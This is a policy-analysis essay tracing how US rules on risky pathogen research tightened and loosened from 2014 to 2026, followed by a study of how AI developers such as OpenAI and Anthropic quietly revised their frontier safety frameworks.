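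The study also considered what malicious people could learn from published research. For influenza, Casagrande concluded that little additional risk remained, because scientists had already published methods for producing the dangerous traits. This argument relies on a high baseline, B, which the two H5N1 papers published in 2012 had helped to raise, so publishing them made later publication easier to defend. Earlier publication does not reduce the risk of accidents.

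### A ratio without a baseline

Casagrande's team could not determine how dangerous any of this work was in absolute terms. Most accidents in biology laboratories start with human error, but the team found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and had to borrow figures from other industries. Comparing two viruses in the same laboratory cancels out much of this uncertainty, because workers could make the same mistakes with either virus.

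But a ratio alone isn't enough to apply the release rule. Suppose the natural strain has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of escaping and killing 10 million people. R is then 0.01 expected deaths a year, and a 25-fold increase raises it to 0.25. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same increase raises R from 100 to 2,500. A funder might accept the first increase and refuse the second, and the study gives no firm basis for deciding which one applies.

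The ratio also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. Casagrande's team first chose the strain behind the 1918 pandemic because the government still allowed research on it, so it seemed a fair measure of the "maximum allowable risk". Almost nothing looks dangerous compared with that strain. In January the team reported that drug resistance was the only change that would make a pandemic strain significantly riskier, and only in rich countries with stockpiles of the drugs.

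Two months later, at a National Academies symposium, Casagrande presented different results that accounted for the immunity people gained from a related flu virus in 2009. With that immunity, a person infected with the 1918 strain would pass it to about 1.2 others, compared with about 1.7 for the strain behind the 1957 pandemic. The 1957 strain therefore ranked as the most dangerous natural one, even though it kills about 0.35% of the people it infects and the 1918 strain kills up to 5%. Relative to the 1957 strain, increased lethality could raise the risk tenfold or more.

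Judging new experiments against work that is already allowed also overlooks how risks add up. An experiment may be less dangerous than research on the 1918 virus and still add its whole risk to the total. Casagrande recognized this problem and called for agreed limits on the riskiest research allowed at each level of containment. He thought much of the public argument came from disagreement about how much risk was acceptable.

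The benefits were even harder to measure. The study identified some that no safer method could provide, such as making seasonal flu viruses grow faster for vaccine production, but it did not estimate how likely or how large any benefit was. In the draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an NSABB working group called the study thorough and generally well done but concluded that nobody could use it to compare a proposed project's risks directly with its benefits.

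Outside critics had little time to examine the study. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment before the NSABB's January meeting and covered only the chapter on accidents. The board was already discussing draft recommendations at that meeting.

### How the pause ended

In May 2016 the NSABB working group proposed extra review for the small subset of experiments likely to produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It decided against a list of banned experiments, though it thought some studies should never go ahead, such as inserting a virulence gene from an unrelated organism into a virus that spreads through the air. For the rest, it offered eight principles, most of them close to the 2013 conditions for H5N1 research. The new ones required that the expected benefits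 justify the risks and that the research be ethically justifiable.

The recommendations did not always follow the study. The working group thought the immune-evasion experiments that scientists commonly use to choose vaccine strains carried no significant risk. Casagrande, commenting as a member of the public, told the NSABB that its draft did not fit well with his findings on such experiments.

The board wanted a policy that officials could adjust as they learned more, and compared this approach to the recombinant DNA guidelines. The NIH had relaxed those guidelines after experts found that the laboratory bacterium was harmless. The 2016 reviewers had no comparable finding about transmissible flu viruses, and they asked the government only to consider a system for collecting data on accidents.

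OSTP turned the advice into guidance in the last days of the Obama administration. Under the *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), any agency that adopted a suitable review process met the requirements for lifting its own pause. The health department adopted one on December 19, 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that day.

Under the original announcement of October 2014, the pause would end once the government adopted a policy, whatever the risk study concluded, so lifting it did not require a finding that the risk was low. A finding that the experiments were much more dangerous than officials had feared might have led them to write a stricter policy, but it would not by itself have kept the pause in place.

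A supporter of the process could reply that officials stopped the work because they had no adequate way to judge it, and resumed it once they had one. A good review process can also lower R by rejecting the worst proposals and requiring better precautions for the others. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, made a similar case in the agency's statement (NIH (2017)). He called the research important for countering fast-evolving viruses and said the new review would help scientists do it safely.

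This defense depends on how well the reviews worked, and as of December 2017 nobody had carried one out. Thomas Inglesby, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012, told reporters that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the pause ended, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward but doubted that the requirement to consider safer methods would stop much. He argued that only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, so a proposal to study that question will always pass. He did not think the answer was very useful, because every natural strain is different.

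### The definitions of 2014 and 2017

The new policy was HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), known as the P3CO framework. It covered different experiments from the ones the government had paused.

| | Funding pause, 2014 | P3CO framework, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses and other pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS only | Any |
| Change that brings work under the rule | More harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air | An enhanced pathogen that is likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans |
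| Surveillance | Allowed, unless scientists altered natural samples in ways that made them more dangerous | Excluded, even if the work makes a pathogen more dangerous |
| Vaccine development and production | No general exclusion | Excluded, even if the work makes a pathogen more dangerous |
| Consequence | No new funding without an exemption | Special review, then possible funding |

P3CO did not require review of some work that the pause had covered, such as an experiment that made a mild flu virus somewhat more harmful but still far from highly virulent. It also brought other work under federal review for the first time. Michael Osterholm gave CIDRAP the example of research on what it would take for Ebola to spread through the air. The pause did not cover Ebola, but P3CO would apply if the experiment was likely to produce an airborne strain.

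Inglesby considered the surveillance exclusion a potentially serious weakness because the reason for making a new virus doesn't change how dangerous it is. In 2014, officials had addressed this by exempting surveillance only if it didn't make natural viruses more dangerous. The 2017 wording dropped that condition. A laboratory could argue that an experiment counted as surveillance because its results would help health officials recognize dangerous mutations, which was also a main argument for the H5N1 transmission studies.

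P3CO was also weaker in some ways than the special 2013 rules for H5N1 that it replaced. Those rules let officials above the NIH veto a project, but under P3CO a department-level group only recommended whether to fund it, and the agency that wanted to fund the research made the final decision. That agency also decided which proposals to send for review. The 2013 rules had required scientists to expect to share their results widely, but P3CO required only that they communicate them responsibly. Osterholm worried that this left open who should see dangerous details, the same problem that had made redaction fail in 2012.

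Whether the threshold fell depends on which earlier date is used for comparison, as with the H5N1 papers. P3CO was looser than the pause, but for most pathogens it was stricter than the rules just before the pause, which required special review only for H5N1 and H7N9 projects. Later policies changed the definitions again, and a July 2026 policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026)).

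### Four reviews

The review group considered only four projects while the framework was in force, according to *Research Reviews*, a record kept by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Two were flu projects that the NIH first funded in 2013 and the pause later stopped. One concerned how H7N9 viruses spread through the air, and the other how bird flu viruses spread between mammals. In 2018 the group judged both acceptable, with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019.

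The department did not announce the approvals, which became public in February 2019 when *Science* reported that the projects came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, who had produced the disputed H5N1 viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested in the *Washington Post* that the government had kept its deliberations secret. OSTP's guidance had asked agencies to be as open as possible about the projects they funded.

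The group judged the most dangerous parts of two of its four cases, projects from 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. This is good evidence that it did not approve work automatically. The institute funded only the safer parts of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

The group's decisions are weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because an experiment could avoid review if the funding agency did not refer it. If 20 proposals met the definition and the agency referred only four, two refusals would stop half of the referred proposals but only a tenth of the dangerous work. The framework may also have discouraged work that never appears in the record, since the Congressional Research Service could find no public data on how many scientists withdrew proposals after a referral. In 2022 the service described the 2019 project as approved with additional precautions, which conflicts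 with the department's own account. If Congress's own analysts could not get a clear picture of one of the first three reviews, other outsiders were unlikely to be able to judge the group's work.

Better evidence does not easily explain the two approvals. Both projects concerned the spread of bird flu in mammals, and Casagrande's team had found that greater transmissibility was the only change that would make bird flu viruses significantly riskier. The new conditions may have reduced the danger considerably, but the department published no estimate of R before or after them. As Lipsitch had predicted, the group also concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well.

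### A tenfold limit on viral growth

Whether the pause or P3CO applied to an experiment depended on what scientists expected it to produce. A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, set a limit on actual results. The grant paid for research on the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people, and scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did some of the work. They made hybrid viruses by putting the spike proteins of newly discovered bat viruses onto a known one, WIV1.

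In May 2016, staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute warned EcoHealth that these experiments might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that WIV1 had never been shown to infect people, and proposed a safeguard. In July, the institute agreed that the pause did not apply and wrote the safeguard into the grant's terms. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on, the scientists had to stop working with it and send the institute their data.

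The scientists later infected mice that had a human version of the protein the viruses use to enter cells. Early in the infection, the lungs of mice with hybrid viruses contained far more than ten times as much viral genetic material as those of mice with WIV1, but the difference had largely disappeared by the end of the experiment. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice with one of the hybrids had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting this immediately. EcoHealth answered that it had described the experiment in a progress report in April 2018, and that the test had measured genetic material rather than viral growth.

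The dispute was possible because the limit on viral growth was a number, with no agreed way to measure growth against it. Suppose that on the second day, the lungs of mice infected with a hybrid virus contain 30,000 units of viral material and those of mice infected with the original virus contain 1,000. On the sixth day, the figures are 1.2 million and 1 million. The hybrid has grown 30 times as well by the first comparison and 1.2 times as well by the second, and a scientist who wants to continue the work can honestly prefer the second.

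The health department's inspector general reported in a January 2023 audit of the grant that the NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply with the limit. The NIH did not conclude that the viruses had exceeded the limit until it read a later progress report, which was nearly two years overdue when the NIH first asked about it. A House subcommittee investigating the pandemic recommended in 2024 that the government stop funding EcoHealth. The health department suspended the organization that May, citing failures that included its handling of the growth limit, and in January 2025 barred it from federal funding for five years.

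None of this shows where Covid-19 came from. The NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have turned into it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH also maintains that the research did not meet the criteria for either the pause or P3CO.

Even a well-enforced growth limit would have been an imperfect substitute for a limit on R. According to Casagrande's team, faster growth makes a laboratory infection more likely, but the chance that a coronavirus starts a pandemic depends mainly on how well it spreads between people. Still, an outsider with the data could argue that somebody had crossed the growth limit. The P3CO criteria offered no similar way to show that a project's benefits failed to "justify" its risks.

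### Evidence, rivals and habit

Better evidence explains the beginning of this episode well, since officials tightened the rules after bad news, as they should have. It also explains part of the new definition, because the study had separated a small group of very dangerous experiments from many fairly safe ones. But it does not explain why the most dangerous group became eligible for funding again. The study gave no absolute estimate of that group's risk and found reasons to worry about transmissible bird flu in particular. The process also offered little protection against wishful thinking, because the NIH, a funder of the paused research, commissioned the study, ran the advisory board's office and managed the deliberations.

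There is little evidence that competition led to the end of the pause. The working group noted that several other countries were doing similar research, but it cited this as a reason for international talks and did not argue that the United States had to resume to keep up. The scientists whose projects had stopped wanted to return to work, but they had wanted this since 2014, so their wishes do not explain why the pause ended when it did.

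Habituation only partly fits this case. The rule was examined through three years of meetings, a thousand-page study and two public symposia, so it did not slip unnoticed. Scientists who had stopped their experiments were also not getting used to doing them. The choice of the 1918 virus as a standard looks more like habituation. NASA's engineers judged new damage to the O-rings against damage they had already accepted, and Casagrande's team likewise began by judging new viruses against one that the government already allowed. But the team then changed the comparison and published the result, which NASA's engineers did not do with their original limit.

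The memory of the accidents may also have faded. Human error had led to the pause, and the risk study's largest gap was data on how often such errors occur. Casagrande argued that laboratories should invest at least as much in studying human error as the nuclear and chemical industries do. Neither OSTP's guidance nor the P3CO framework required anyone to collect those data before the experiments resumed.

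## Stricter rules after 2020, and whether thresholds only relax

Since 2020, US rules on risky pathogen research have mostly become stricter. Federal advisers called for wider review in 2023, the Biden administration wrote a tougher policy in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced that policy with a funding ban in July 2026. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban can apply to any pathogen. Although the pause ended after three years, these later changes suggest that thresholds don't always relax once an accident is far enough in the past.

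Of the three explanations, only better evidence readily predicts a stricter rule. It therefore matters what officials had learned before each of these steps.

### The Boston experiment

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the Covid virus causes milder disease. They gave the original virus Omicron's spike protein and infected a strain of mice that is very sensitive to Covid. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*, while the original virus had killed 100% in earlier research. Omicron itself caused only mild, non-fatal infections, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. The *Daily Mail* announced a "new deadly Covid strain". The next day, an NIH official said the university should have discussed the work with the agency beforehand.

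P3CO applied to enhanced pathogens, and whether this virus counted as enhanced depended on which strain it was compared with. It was deadlier to mice than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought the experiment appeared to meet the criteria for federal review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider the risk particularly high, because the coronavirus was already everywhere and had evolved far beyond the variants in the hybrid. In the release rule's terms, he thought the marginal risk was small.

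The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to notify the NIH. Its safety committee and the city's public health commission had approved them. The scientists had credited five NIH grants in their paper, but Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* explains that three of the credits were mistakes and that the other two grants had paid for shared equipment. Under P3CO, the source of the money could determine whether anyone in the federal government reviewed an experiment, even though it has no effect on R.

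In September, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a similar study without receiving a public rebuke. They infected mice with coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike. The FDA said the study fell outside P3CO because its purpose was to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Outside experts replied that good intentions cannot exempt an experiment from review. Thomas Inglesby added that nobody is in charge of searching published papers for such work, so which experiments the public hears about depends on chance. The rebuke to Boston University followed a headline, and nobody had shown that its experiment was more dangerous than the FDA's.

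### Advice to widen the rules

P3CO told funding agencies to refer proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. *Public Health Preparedness* (January 2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the health department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One official could refer any proposal with a 1% chance of producing such a pathogen while another waited for a 50% chance, and both could say they were following the rule.

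Nine days later, the NSABB voted unanimously for a draft report that called the definitions too narrow. P3CO covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. NSABB (2023) recommended reviewing work that would make a pathogen at least moderately transmissible or virulent, if the result would probably pose a severe threat to public health or national security. The board also wanted to end the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work and extend oversight to privately funded research.

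Covid had shown why requiring high virulence was a mistake. It killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, so an official could have decided that a similar virus was not "highly virulent" and skipped the review. Inglesby had warned in 2012 that even a much milder H5N1 could endanger millions, but an actual pandemic was harder to dismiss than a calculation.

The order of events suggests that Covid did not prompt this review and that the Boston headlines had little influence on it. The health department asked for the review in January 2020, and the pandemic then delayed it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). NSABB (2022) had already called for covering less deadly but highly transmissible pathogens in a draft released a month before the Boston dispute. In 2016, the board had also recommended covering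 privately funded research, without result.

Political interest in such advice had grown by 2023. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that congressional Republicans were preparing to question Anthony Fauci about pathogen research and that the Biden administration had signaled it was willing to act. Covid therefore helps explain why the government listened to the board, although expert reasoning explains most of what the board recommended.

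Many researchers thought the board had gone too far. In a commentary published the day before the vote, 150 virologists warned that cumbersome rules could leave people more vulnerable to future outbreaks. The virologist Angela Rasmussen asked who would decide what counted as "reasonable" and "anticipated", and whether the change would affect a few more studies or basically all of virology.

### A policy that never took effect

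In May 2024 OSTP released a policy that combined the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on research that could help make weapons. It would have sent more studies to special review, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

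Universities had prepared to follow the policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready.

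The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* criticized the 2024 policy for relying on self-reporting. The complaint was reasonable, since funding agencies would still have decided which projects needed closer scrutiny. The White House also said that laboratory incidents had probably caused both Covid and the 1977 Russian flu. The origin of Covid remains disputed, and Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* objected to using the lab-leak theory to justify the order.

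None of these reasons was a new measurement of how dangerous the experiments are. The clearest difference between May 2024 and May 2025 was the new administration. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had both said that such research created the Covid virus. But a change of party is not enough to explain the order, because Trump's first administration had lifted the funding pause in 2017, before Covid.

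The NIH stopped accepting applications for the research two days after the order. It told the scientists it already funded to check their own projects by June 30, and NIH (2025) ruled out exceptions for any project that met the definition. In July the agency suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. A letter from the NIH's deputy director listed 172 more awards for possible suspension.

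Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, accused the NIH's virology staff of failing to report even the most obvious cases. He said the agency should have stopped dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu.

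If he is right, a very strict order stopped fairly safe work and let the most dangerous work continue. The number of suspensions is therefore a poor measure of caution. Stopping 40 projects that each have an R of 0.01 expected deaths prevents 0.4 expected deaths, while stopping one project with an R of 1 prevents 1.

OSTP missed its September 2, 2025 deadline by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the policy until August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

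### What the 2026 policy bans

The administration released the replacement on July 28, 2026. Under OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dangerous gain-of-function research has two features. First, it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
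- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive drugs, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as serious losses of agricultural trade or a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

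The list alone would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. Making a tuberculosis bacterium resistant to a drug fits the third outcome. The H5N1 ferret experiments fit the fourth, and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus fits the last. The second feature, the vaguer of the two, separates banned experiments from routine ones.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
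| Research that "could potentially" be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after an independent board reviews it to make sure that it is not |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

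Whether an experiment is banned or reviewed can depend on whether its risk is "substantial" or only potential. The policy leaves out results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, though it gives no figures. Officials could put an experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible in either category. GAO had made the same complaint about the phrase "reasonably anticipated".

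The policy also appears to rule out two of the ways dangerous work can become acceptable. Scientists whose project might qualify must write a plan to ensure that they do no dangerous gain-of-function research, including any necessary changes to the experiment. Promising to do the dangerous version in a safer laboratory does not seem to be enough. There is also no exception for experiments that laboratories elsewhere already perform, so a rise in B does not make the work acceptable either. Reviewers should still weigh a contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. Agency heads can request a review within 30 days if the work is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

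Enforcement begins with the lead scientist, who must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions. For doubtful cases, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps analyze the risks and benefits. An official there certifies every application under penalty of law. A single government-wide board then reviews potentially dangerous projects and recommends whether to fund them. Scientists who realize midway that their work may be banned must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

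Much of this still relies on self-reporting, which was the White House's main complaint about the 2024 policy. But each year the board may audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their proposals are not dangerous. At the maximum rate, a scientist who made four false statements would have a 68% chance of being audited at least once. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report any such work every year. The ban also excludes purely computational research, such as designing a pathogen with software, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

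### The dispute over preparedness

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with a single clear standard. Supporters also doubt that the banned experiments are worth their risk. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said that this research does not protect anyone from pandemics and that a leak could cause one.

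ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, believes the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should instead invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. He would lower R through safeguards, an option the policy seems to rule out. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, similarly argued in Infection Control Today (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens*, 2026) that prevention depends on studying the most threatening pathogens.

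Some people who wanted tighter rules are also uneasy. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Vague rules can also stop work they were never meant to cover, as may have happened during the 2014 pause.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (February 2026) reviewed studies and reports on what this kind of research has achieved. The sources broadly agreed that it can be dangerous but disagreed about whether it had led to vaccines or drugs. Of the eight experts GAO also interviewed, four said it had helped to produce treatments or vaccines for particular viruses, and four said it had not. None of the sources identified an outbreak that had definitively resulted from the research, although one expert thought it had caused Covid "beyond a reasonable doubt".

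These findings support a limited version of the ban. Because T depends on the expected benefits, a funder who begins to doubt them can reasonably lower T without any new evidence of danger. This is a good argument against making bird flu more transmissible, because an accident could do enormous harm. It is a much weaker argument against tuberculosis research, because the disease is already widespread and a laboratory accident would add comparatively little harm.

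### Thresholds that follow the last alarm

A fourth explanation, which accounts for both the tightening and the loosening, is that officials set thresholds in response to the most recent alarming event and the politics around it. The 2013 funding criteria followed the H5N1 controversy, the 2014 pause followed the laboratory accidents, and the 2024 and 2026 policies came out of the argument over Covid.

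One objection is that an alarming event is also evidence about risk. Suppose nature causes a pandemic in 20% of decades, and a funder thinks research causes one in either 1% or 10% of decades, with equal odds. The funder's average estimate for research is 5.5% per decade. If a pandemic then occurs and nobody can tell where it came from, that estimate should rise to about 6.3%. If investigators prove that research caused it, the estimate should rise to about 9.2%. Covid therefore justified somewhat more caution even among people unsure of its origin, apart from what it taught them about viruses with low death rates.

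But that reasoning does not explain why officials rebuked Boston University and not the FDA, why so many of the first suspended projects were on tuberculosis, or why the White House discarded a stricter policy the day before it was due to take effect. The alarm explanation fits these details better. It predicts that officials will pay most attention to work that has made the news, that they will aim new rules more at the last scare than at the largest risk, and that a new government will want its own policy even when the old one has the same aim.

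It also predicts that undramatic problems, such as the missing data on human error in laboratories, will go unsolved. GAO's 2023 recommendation to define "reasonably anticipated" was still open in December 2025, although two administrations had set out to rewrite the rules by then.

Habituation predicts that the 2026 ban will erode slowly if nothing goes wrong. Under the alarm explanation, the ban could be reversed suddenly, because the next frightening event might be a natural outbreak. If H5N1 began to spread between people, critics could blame the ban for a late vaccine, and officials might approve experiments they had recently refused to fund. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years, so a scare of either kind could shape the next version.

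This explanation is too flexible, since it can fit almost anything. If there is a biological scare every three years, every policy change will come within three years of one. Some changes also have no obvious alarm behind them, such as the review that the health department requested in January 2020. In August 2026, after public listening sessions, the NIH proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar. The draft (NIH 2026) would extend oversight to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research, so it would tighten some thresholds and relax others.

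## How AI developers rewrote their own thresholds

The NIH proposed its new guidelines in public before adopting them, but an AI developer can replace its frontier safety framework overnight, and outsiders then have to work out what has changed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared each with the next.

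### Three-quarters of the changes loosened a commitment

Seven of the developers had published at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that bound the company to a practice, whether it used "must" or only "may", and treated a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

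Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Meta changed its rule for a model with a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs, and their overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

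The 75% excludes new commitments, of which Zhu found 173. If every addition counted as a tightening, loosened commitments would make up about 48% of all changes. That would be too generous, because a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop. But the 75% alone could mislead readers into thinking the frameworks only shrank, when Meta, for example, added 57 commitments in a single revision.

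Zhu also checked whether a reader could have learned from the developers' own changelogs and announcements what had changed and in which direction. For 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, a reader could not. These figures leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. The gap comes more from vague descriptions than from omissions. Developers failed to mention even the general subject of 33% of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings, figures too close to tell apart. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds. One of them had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate, and the revision dropped both the number and the dates.

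Language models did most of the coding and all of the independent checking. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded any of them. When two other models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on what the companies had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, although their totals were similar. All of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is a possible source of bias because the study includes Anthropic's policy.

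The twelve pairs also leave out five Anthropic revisions that the company published with every edit marked, so the study omits the cases where a developer was most open. Zhu traced one of the five as a check and found five material changes, four of them weakenings and one an addition.

A count gives every commitment the same weight, however much danger it controls. It also can't show why a company loosened a rule, which requires reading the documents.

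### OpenAI's change of scale

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) committed to rating its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would score each model on the same tests with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

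Fortune compared two different scales when it reported that OpenAI had once stopped at "medium" but might now release a "critical" model. The 2023 limit applied to a model with its safeguards working, while the levels in the April 2025 version describe what a model can do when it almost never refuses a request.

Suppose a model could guide someone with basic training in biology through making a known weapon, but its filters stop nearly all such requests. Under the 2023 rules, it might have scored high without the filters and medium with them, so OpenAI could have released it. Under the 2025 rules, it counts as High capability however good its filters are, but OpenAI can still release it if the filters are adequate.

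The more important change is in what OpenAI has to show about the safeguards. In its changelog, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on the safeguarded model. The criticism has some force. If a filter blocks 198 of 200 test questions, the model gets at most 1% of them right, but a user who finds one reliable way around the filter can get all 200 answers. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, for example by having experts try to defeat it. This should give a better estimate of residual risk, R. (The 2023 version had also promised to test safeguarded models under the worst known conditions, which would have dealt with part of the problem.)

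The new method, however, has no passing score. Under the old one, an outsider who learned that OpenAI had released a model that scored "high" after safeguards could have said that the company broke its rule. Now an internal committee decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If they accept somewhat more risk each year, outsiders will not be able to tell from any published number.

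OpenAI also changed the definitions of its risk levels, making Critical harder to reach for biological and chemical weapons but easier to reach for hacking. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The 2025 definition leaves this out, so such a model would count as High and OpenAI could keep developing it under that level's rules. For hacking, the 2023 definition required working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires them only in many well-protected critical systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the 2025 definition because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many such systems, a finding that would not have met the 2023 definition on its own.

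The main text of the 2023 framework made no allowance for rivals. The 2025 version added the competitor clause and its conditions, which include a public acknowledgment. But rivals can also influence ordinary release decisions, where those conditions do not apply. When the internal committee judges whether safeguards are adequate, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models.

A rival's poorly guarded model could therefore lead the committee to approve safeguards it would otherwise have rejected. This would not formally count as an adjustment, so OpenAI would not have to acknowledge one.

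OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for minimizing risk, whereas Zhu classified 30 changes as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment and 2 as strengthening one, and found 10 additions. Both descriptions have some basis, since the new text explains the safeguards in far more detail but contains fewer binding commitments. The changelog disclosed the new approach to rivals but did not mention that a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing had become optional.

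In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it did. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company told Axios and others on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, for structured safety arguments about training runs, as work in progress. OpenAI appears to have been writing rules for its most dangerous models when it already had one, which is when strict rules are most burdensome.

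### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's September 2023 policy matched capability levels to sets of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A footnote allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

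In October 2024 Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the details had become more flexible. If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, it now had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk, and its chief executive could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as a weakening of the pause that was not listed in the changelog. Anthropic would still pause training if the new model matched the capability of one whose security was not yet good enough, and would delete a model as a last resort.

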